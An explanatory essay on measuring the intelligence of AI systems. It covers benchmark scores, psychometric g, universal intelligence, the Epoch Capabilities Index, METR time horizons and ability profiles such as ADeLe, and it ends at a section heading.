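# Measuring Intelligence Across Different Kinds of AI System and Anticipating How They Fail

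## What is measured, and in which kinds of system

Measuring machine intelligence is an attempt to express in comparable numbers how well an artificial system performs tasks that require thought from a person. Researchers usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The practice borrows much from human intelligence testing. However, an artificial system can outperform specialists at a hard task and then fail at one that most people find easy, a difficulty that is seldom as pronounced when testing humans.

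Two papers dated 24 November 2026, both about Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, give an example. *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (Žužić, 2026) presents a proof that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. (A solid is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in an egg or a cube.) The Swiss mathematician Hugo Hadwiger posed the problem in 1957, and the best general guarantee before this proof was 14 copies, according to Infobae's *Gemini 4 Carbon de Google resolvió un problema matemático de 70 años* (2026). The proof replaces the copies with distant lamps and counts how many are needed to light the whole surface. Two lamps on opposite sides light everything except a thin closed curve around the middle, and for a well-chosen direction six more light the curve. Inc. Russia reports that an experimental system built on Gemini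 4 Carbon found the proof with minimal intervention by the researchers, and that another agent built on the same model translated it into Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The human authors checked the reasoning and wrote it up, but referees have not yet reviewed the proof.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One of them shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts come in families of four close variants. A model attempts each variant four times and gets credit for the family only if all 16 answers are correct. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon got credit for 80.5% of families, which means it gave at least one wrong answer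 in about one family in five.

Both the successes in research mathematics and the failures on the easy exam need some discounting. As Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős*, announced successes are hard to judge because nobody outside the laboratories knows how many open problems AI systems have tried and failed to solve. When they gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. The exam, by contrast, oversamples weak spots, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, while the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. The conditions also differed, since the geometry proof came from a model with special software around it and the exam allowed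 no web search or code. The contrast that remains is narrower but still odd, because a model that can contribute to research mathematics can do nearly all of these easy tasks but does not do them every time.

That gap raises three questions. Is the ability of AI systems better described by one number, by a profile of several, or by neither? What errors does each design make that people find hard to understand? And how can anyone test a system's judgement before letting it decide? The answers depend on one another. A single score is useful because it helps predict performance on untested tasks from performance on tested ones. For example, a person who does well at arithmetic and vocabulary will probably do well at an unfamiliar puzzle. Strange errors are those that a competent person would not make and that observers find hard to predict or explain. They weaken the inference because a good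 score no longer rules them out. A decision to automate relies on the same inference, since no test covers every case that a system will meet in use.

A benchmark score depends on the choice of questions as well as on the system. In early 2025, chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests (University of Sydney, 2026), but on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. Much of the drop came from selection, because the organisers had removed every question that leading models could answer. Even so, the scores above 90% were a poor guide to how chatbots would do on this exam.

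### Capability, reliability and judgement

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, inferred from its performance on tasks. Reliability means succeeding every time a task is repeated or slightly varied. Judgement is how sound a system's decisions are in cases that no rule settles, including decisions about whether to pass a case to a person.

Humanity's First Exam separates capability from reliability. Given four attempts, the five best models solved every family at least once, but the share of families they got right every time averaged only 85.8%. An average score on single attempts does not determine the second figure, which also depends on how errors are distributed across families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have had about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of getting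 16 out of 16 right. The actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Concentrated errors are easier to manage than scattered ones if someone can identify those families in advance.

The exam leaves judgement aside, since every prompt has one right answer and a model has nothing to gain by declining to give it.

### The kinds of system

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "tumour", on a fixed list. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled until the right label tends to get the highest score. A picture of something that is not on the list still gets one of the labels, unless the developers have given the classifier a way to reject it.

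Game-playing programs take in a position and return a move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, and its only feedback was the result of each game. It searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. Because a game has an exact aim and fixed, complete rules, a program's strength is unusually easy to measure by having programs play one another and counting the wins.

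A scoring model takes recorded facts about one person or case (income, past payments, earlier arrests) and returns a numerical estimate of the chance of some event, such as a borrower defaulting. Developers fit it to old records in which the outcome is known. The recorded outcome can differ from the one people care about. For example, a model fitted to arrest records predicts arrests rather than offences, and some offences never lead to an arrest.

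Language models take in text, and now often images, and produce text piece by piece. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece in a very large body of writing, then train it further with examples and rewards so that it gives answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. This training does not limit the model to a fixed list of tasks. The same model may translate a contract, write a program and read a sign in an image, which is why most of the argument about general ability in AI concerns language models.

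An agent is a language model inside a loop of software that carries out the model's chosen actions, such as opening a web page or running code, and feeds the results back until the task is finished. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* contrasts this work, which involves many decisions, corrections and tool calls, with producing one answer to one prompt. Developers often also train the underlying model on whole tasks and reward it for completing them. The software around a model during a test is its harness, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. An agent's score measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness can change the score drastically. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved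 the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

AI systems differ so much in design that they can hardly be given the same tests. For example, a chess program cannot take a vocabulary test, and a credit-scoring model cannot describe a photograph. The statistical methods psychologists use to look for general ability require scores from many test-takers on the same set of tests. Among AI systems, such scores are available mainly for language models.

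### Correlation, components and factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when scores on two tests rise together exactly along a straight line, 0 when there is no straight-line trend between them, and below 0 when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. When every pair of tests in a set has a correlation above 0, the set shows a positive manifold. Human test scores show this pattern so regularly that *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) calls it a well-established fact.

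Five tests give ten pairwise correlations, which are hard to take in at once, so principal component analysis condenses them. The analyst first rescales each test so that its mean is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. The five tests then have a total variance of 5. The analyst next finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. The component's variance is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue divided by 5 is the share of the total variance that the component accounts for. Further components do the same with the variance that remains.

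Suppose that all ten pairs correlate at 0.8. The tests are then interchangeable as far as the statistics go, and the best weights are equal. Adding up the five scores gives a sum whose variance has two parts: 1 for each of the five tests, and 0.8 counted twice for each of the ten pairs. That makes 5 + 16 = 21. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by 5, which gives 4.2. The shortcut is

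eigenvalue = 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2

share of the variance = 4.2 / 5 = 84%

The other four components have an eigenvalue of 0.2 each. If the correlations were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the first eigenvalue would be 2.2 and its share 44%. With no correlation, every component would have a share of 20%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the first component's usual share for human tests at 40% to 60%. The formula also works tolerably on real scores, where correlations are uneven. In Krakauer's small sample of 19 models, five AI benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.71 after he removes the general rise in scores over time. The formula then gives a share of 77%, the same as he reports.

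Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, and people often use the two names loosely. A component is a summary that the analyst computes from the scores. Factor analysis instead assumes a hidden quantity, the factor, and treats each score as that factor multiplied by a weight, plus a remainder peculiar to the test. In the example, one factor with a weight of about 0.89 on every test reproduces all ten correlations, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. This factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The component's 84% is slightly higher because it includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. When a single factor accounts for much of the variation across many tests, psychologists call it a general factor.

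Neither method shows why the scores correlate. For example, six unrelated skills might vary equally among the test-takers, and each of five tests might add up five of those skills, leaving out a different one. Any two tests then share four of their five skills, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. This gives the same table of correlations as before, so the first component again accounts for 84% of the variance and a single factor fits perfectly, even though the example includes no general ability. The one skill that all five tests use makes up only a fifth of each score.

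### Where the dispute began

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what causes this kind of pattern. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that scores on quite different mental tests correlated positively, and he attributed this to one general factor, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests may correlate because each draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes, with no general capacity behind them. The six-skill example follows his argument. Louis Thurstone objected in 1938 that a single factor lumps together abilities that are informative when kept apart. In 1983 Howard Gardner went further and argued for several distinct intelligences, including musical and bodily ones.

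Krakauer sorts these positions by distinguishing two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is the first component of a set of test scores, a regularity that anyone with the data can compute. Psychological *g* is a single capacity in the mind that makes the scores correlate. Thomson could accept psychometric *g* while denying psychological *g*, and most apparent disagreement about whether *g* exists is about psychological *g*.

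The best evidence that psychometric *g* is more than an accident of test choice comes from comparing separate sets of tests. Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults' scores on three batteries, 42 tests in total, a separate factor analysis for each battery. Different psychologists had put the batteries together with different ideas of what intelligence includes, yet the three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Johnson and colleagues also explain that comparing different ways of extracting a factor from the *same* tests would not have been useful evidence. Those factors agree almost automatically, because any two sums of positively correlated scores with positive weights tend towards a correlation of 1 as the number of scores grows. Agreement between different batteries is harder to get, but it does not refute Thomson, because two broad batteries that sample the same pool of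 small processes would also agree.

A positive manifold, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, has more possible causes in language models. Krakauer points out that developers train these models on overlapping collections of text and design each release to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to do better than older ones at everything. That history alone could produce a positive manifold.

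## The case for a single scale of capability

Shared training may explain why AI benchmarks correlate, but a single scale could still be useful. The strongest case for one rests only on how well it predicts results on tests a system has not yet taken, and needs no theory of what intelligence is. In Krakauer's terms, psychometric *g* is enough for this purpose, and its cause matters only if it affects how far people can trust the predictions.

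One can build a single scale of capability either from a definition of intelligence that covers every possible agent or from existing benchmark scores.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed the definitions that psychologists had proposed and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the rounds. A better agent also keeps track of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

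The measure adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
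- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about a thousandth of that weight. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark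 10 as correct, and agents that expect simple patterns similarly score higher under these weights.

The sum has no term for how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a chess program, a language model or a person pressing buttons. Legg and Hutter use it to compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations. Deep Blue earns nearly the full reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight. The basic learner scores higher overall because it earns a little reward in many simple environments.

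Nobody can compute Υ, however. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter therefore offer Υ as a definition rather than a test, and suggest approximating it by generating random programs to serve as environments and weighting an agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates approach the true value only as computation grows without limit.

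### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes many lines in most languages, but someone could design a language in which a single symbol means "chess". In the theory, the reference machine is equivalent to the language. Switching machines changes any K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one machine to the other. This hardly matters for compressing a long file, but a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

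Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the effect can be extreme. They put 99.9% of the weight on one environment, in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Agents that happen to start with the right action score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

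One reply is to look for a natural machine and rule out contrived ones. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the ranking never settles. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine does not help either, since someone must then choose the standard. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a desirable property, meaning that an environment and its copy with rewards and punishments swapped should have the same weight. This would defeat the trick with the first action, because an agent would lose in the copy exactly what it gained in the original. But a symmetric machine can still give chess more weight than everything else. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) narrows the search, though not to a specific machine, by arguing that a class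 of machines with good properties cannot be free to weight other machines arbitrarily.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests instead that the dependence could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. If the chosen machine makes chess-like environments the easiest to program, Υ measures chess intelligence. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it gives up the single scale, because each choice of machine defines a different one.

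Other critics object to favouring simplicity at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Universal intelligence shows that a single scale for every kind of agent is a coherent idea, but it does not settle which scale to use, and the ranking of real systems depends on that choice.

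### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, starts from existing scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

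Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1 and the model is 2 units above the difficulty, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. A model 2 units below should score about 12%. The slope reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to solving most of them.

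The same formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and set the easy one's difficulty at 0. Model A has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, so its capability is 2. Model B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is still unknown. A third model has taken both and scored 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. These scores put its capability 1.5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.5 units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model B's capability is therefore also 3, one unit above A's. The formula also predicts that B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark and A about 27% on the hard one.

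With real data, Ho and colleagues have to estimate the values for all models and benchmarks at once. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer results. A program starts with the same values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them until the squared gaps between expected and actual scores are as small as possible. Since the formula uses only differences between C and D, the data cannot fix a zero point or a unit. Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

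In September 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed the model at 167. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is at about 126. No single benchmark covers such a range well. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which leaves little room to measure further progress. It scores 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, which is too hard to measure what GPT-4 can do.

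Researchers use the index mainly to track how fast AI is improving. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public scale. At that rate, the top value would have risen from 150 in August 2025 to about 164 by September 2026, and their trend held up fairly well. They also found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024. That finding deserves more caution, because their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

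Describing how fast models improve also assumes that a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, with good reason. The points are equal only because the method assumes a logistic curve. Someone could stretch the top half of the scale, adjust the curves to match and get exactly the same predicted scores. The models would stay in the same order, but progress that had looked steady could appear to accelerate. The case for a single scale rests mainly on predicting scores, which the stretching doesn't affect.

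### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret: human working time. It estimates how long a person with the relevant skills takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, but it may finish the others in minutes, so the horizon does not measure how long the agent can work unattended.

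METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, METR can't reliably estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Epoch AI reports that when it launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of nearly 40 hours, but METR's tasks are too short to check this.

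### How well one number predicts

Ho and colleagues measure the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² is 0.81. That is high for one number per model, but the index was fitted to those same scores, so the R² shows how well it summarises known results. Their comparison with METR's data is closer to a forecast. They used about 60% of the models to fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it against the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data.

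Some of this success arises because newer models beat much older ones at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the same warning about the median correlation of 0.73 that it found between benchmarks. A single number can mislead when models are close in capability. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, o3-mini at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both have an index value of 138.6, but o3-mini scored 64% on the mock AIME and Claude scored 40%, so the index alone would not have helped someone choose between them for mathematics.

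How far the predictions extend also depends on why one number works. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses principal component analysis to find one dominant dimension in the scores, describes two possible explanations. On the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. On the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Both explanations predict nearly the same benchmark scores, but on tasks that no developer has worked on, the index would still predict well under the deep explanation and could fail badly under the contingent one. The essay leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. A test on something unusual would be better evidence, but outsiders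 cannot easily tell what is unusual for a model because they do not know what it was trained on.

Even if the deep explanation is right, it applies only to systems that can take the tests. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an index value, and it warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. Legg and Hutter's measure covers chess programs too, but it is a sum that nobody can compute. Defenders of the single scale therefore have to concede that the index ranks language models against one another and does not measure the other designs.

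## The case for a profile of several abilities

Two models with the same value on Epoch AI's index can differ greatly in mathematics, as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 did. Supporters of capability profiles, which give a separate level for each of several abilities, think this problem is common. They argue that systems with the same average can fail on different work, so a user needs to know which abilities a task demands and which the system has. Suppose a test is half medical questions and half logic puzzles. A system that answers all the medical questions and none of the puzzles scores the same 50% as a system that does the reverse, but only the first would be useful to a pharmacist.

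In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) add that a weaker system can be the better one to deploy if its failures follow from demands that people can identify. An organisation can then keep tasks with those demands for its staff. If the failures are unpredictable, someone has to check everything, which uses up most of the time saved. They compare a system to a high jumper. Knowing that she can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

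The high-jump comparison is a good argument against averages, but not against a single scale, because Epoch AI's index is a single scale that also separates a model's capability from a benchmark's difficulty. The case for a profile also depends on tasks being hard in different ways that a single difficulty score can't describe.

### How ADeLe works

The most detailed method for building such profiles is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe places tasks and systems on the same scales.

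It starts with 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating how much of one thing a task requires. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a task harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, and volume is how long a competent person would need to do it. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

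Each rubric runs from level 0 (not needed) to level 5 and above, with three example tasks at each level. To make levels comparable across rubrics, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could solve the task, or about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The language model GPT-4o then reads a rubric and a task, reasons step by step and gives a whole number. People are not tested on the task to set its level.

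Take an invented task. Six nurses have to cover seven night shifts under eight rules, such as that nobody works two nights in a row. Only one rota satisfies all the rules, and the question is who works on Sunday. Reasonable ratings might be:

- logical reasoning: 4
- volume: 3
- quantitative reasoning: 2
- verbal comprehension: 2
- knowledge of applied sciences: 1
- modelling other minds: 0

With six possible answers, the unguessability is 5/6, or about 83%.

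To measure a system's abilities, researchers run it on a large collection of rated tasks and plot its success rate against the demand level on each rubric. Most tasks need several abilities at once, so the curve for one ability uses only tasks on which no other demand is higher. The rota, which demands logical reasoning at level 4 and quantitative reasoning at level 2, counts towards the logical curve but not the quantitative one, because a system that failed on the logic would look bad at arithmetic even if it wasn't. They then fit a logistic curve to the points and define the system's ability as the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

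Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% of the tasks used for that curve right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 tasks 500 times would lower this average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

Suppose one system has an ability of 3 in logical reasoning and 5 in applied sciences, and another has 5 and 3. Their averages are equal. If success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the first has a 27% chance of getting the rota right and the second 73%. For a question about drug interactions that demands applied science at level 4 and little logic, the chances are reversed.

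This calculation uses only the largest demand. To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each model's past successes and failures. The forest takes all 19 ratings of a new task and estimates the probability that the model will succeed.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1. They compared their predictor with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success and a random forest that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers representing what words mean). Both of these work from the text of the question.

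The first number in each cell below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

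| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The ratings rank familiar questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, though they are better calibrated. Their advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which is when a prediction is most useful. A model's average benchmark score can't rank questions because it gives every question the same probability.

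However, the predictions were worse for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figure for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail. This is a bigger problem in late 2026, since the best models are now far more capable than o1. The shortage also means that any ability above 5 in the profiles is an extrapolation, based partly on the curves' built-in assumption that success falls to zero at level 20.

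It is also unclear how much of the success comes from using many abilities. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that six of the 19 ratings predict almost as well as the full set, with an average loss of 0.01 to 0.03. For o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks, the six did slightly better (0.74 against 0.71). Three ratings that aren't abilities (atypicality, volume and unguessability) also predict fairly well on their own. The random forest uses only the ratings and the model's record, not the ability profile. These results are good evidence for rating tasks before giving them to a model, but weaker evidence that models have 18 separate abilities.

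### What the ratings show about benchmarks

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does, a property psychologists call construct validity. Zhou and colleagues look for two faults. A benchmark lacks specificity if it also demands abilities it isn't meant to test, and it lacks sensitivity if its questions cover only a narrow range of difficulty on the ability it is meant to test.

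A set of Chinese civil service questions meant to measure logical reasoning also requires considerable use of most of the other abilities, so a low score could have several causes. TimeQA and TempReason are meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions span too narrow a range of difficulty to separate good systems from very good ones. Most of the 20 benchmarks studied require almost no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

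The amount of work in a question can also make results misleading. An exercise with ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder than a single addition but needs no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues say that benchmark designers often make questions harder in this way, which makes systems look less able than they are.

The profiles of the 15 models also show that larger models mostly had more knowledge, while reasoning models were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. An average would hide this difference. Reasoning models also did better on questions about other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

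### Profiles for workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to choosing which work to automate. They began with 18 abilities that most jobs need, including working memory, planning and recognising emotions. This list differs from ADeLe's and has no rubrics for academic subjects. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated questions from 22 benchmarks, which left 19,535 usable items. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities because the raters hardly agreed about them: attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They then merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, because many of the abilities tended to be needed for the same questions and could not be distinguished in the data.

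Their method also needs a rule for how abilities combine. Suppose a task needs language and planning, and a system is two levels above the demand for language but two below the demand for planning. If strengths fully make up for weaknesses, its chance of success is 50%. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance is 12%. Prunty and colleagues use a rule in between, which gives 21% in this example (leaving out a constant that their formula adds).

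Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had chosen, because nobody knows the true abilities of a real model. The correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84 across the eight dimensions, and the lowest was 0.76. The method recovered the shape of each profile well, but it could recover the overall level only by estimating the constant for all the agents together. With a separate constant for each agent, the correlation for overall level fell from 0.98 to 0.12. Comparing levels therefore requires a group of systems, whereas an ADeLe profile depends only on one system's own results. The simulated agents also followed the equations that the method uses to estimate abilities. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore shows only that the method works if those equations are right, and that real systems may not follow them.

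They then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. All six had similar profiles, with semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition at the top. Object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) was at the bottom, just below instrumental reasoning. The estimated abilities were 5.6 for semantic memory and 1.2 for instrumental reasoning, but the models got nearly the same share of questions right for each, 59% of those that need semantic memory and 57% of those that need instrumental reasoning. Nearly every question needs both, so the gap between the estimates depends heavily on how the equations divide the credit.

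Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees to find out what jobs require. Each person chose five important work activities and, for each, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. These points measure how important an ability is to an activity, not the level of ability required. A receptionist, for example, may depend on language all day without needing it at a high level. The resulting suitability scores can be used to rank systems for an activity, but not to estimate how likely a system is to do it successfully.

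Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, so the profile was hardly more useful than a single ranking for choosing among these six models. It may help more in deciding which work to give a model, but the present battery is poorly suited to assessing models for demanding work. None of its questions reaches level 5 on any of the eight dimensions, and at most 7% of the questions that need a given ability reach level 4. The estimate of 5.6 for semantic memory is therefore above anything the models were tested on. The battery is also mostly text, and the models had no tools or external memory, which could make up for some of their weaknesses at work.

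### Profiles taken from human psychology

Other researchers have taken their dimensions more directly from the study of people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It bases its ten domains on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that psychologists built from statistical analysis of test scores. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

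Each domain is worth 10% of a total AGI score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Like any average, the total can hide a very low score in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it couldn't store memories. The equal weights are also a choice, and different weights could change how two systems rank.

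Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes ten faculties based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It also proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then showing where each system falls in the range of human results. This would give the levels a clearer meaning than ADeLe's rule of thumb, but it requires testing many people on every faculty.

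The lists differ on what is worth measuring. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative for AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give the two domains a fifth of the total score. A list taken from human test scores can also miss basic abilities, because statistics on those scores can reveal only abilities on which people differ. Nearly all adults, for example, can follow an object that passes behind a screen. Prunty and colleagues make a similar point about recruitment, where employers look for what distinguishes applicants and take basic abilities for granted, which they can't do with an AI system.

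### Who chooses the dimensions and who rates the tasks

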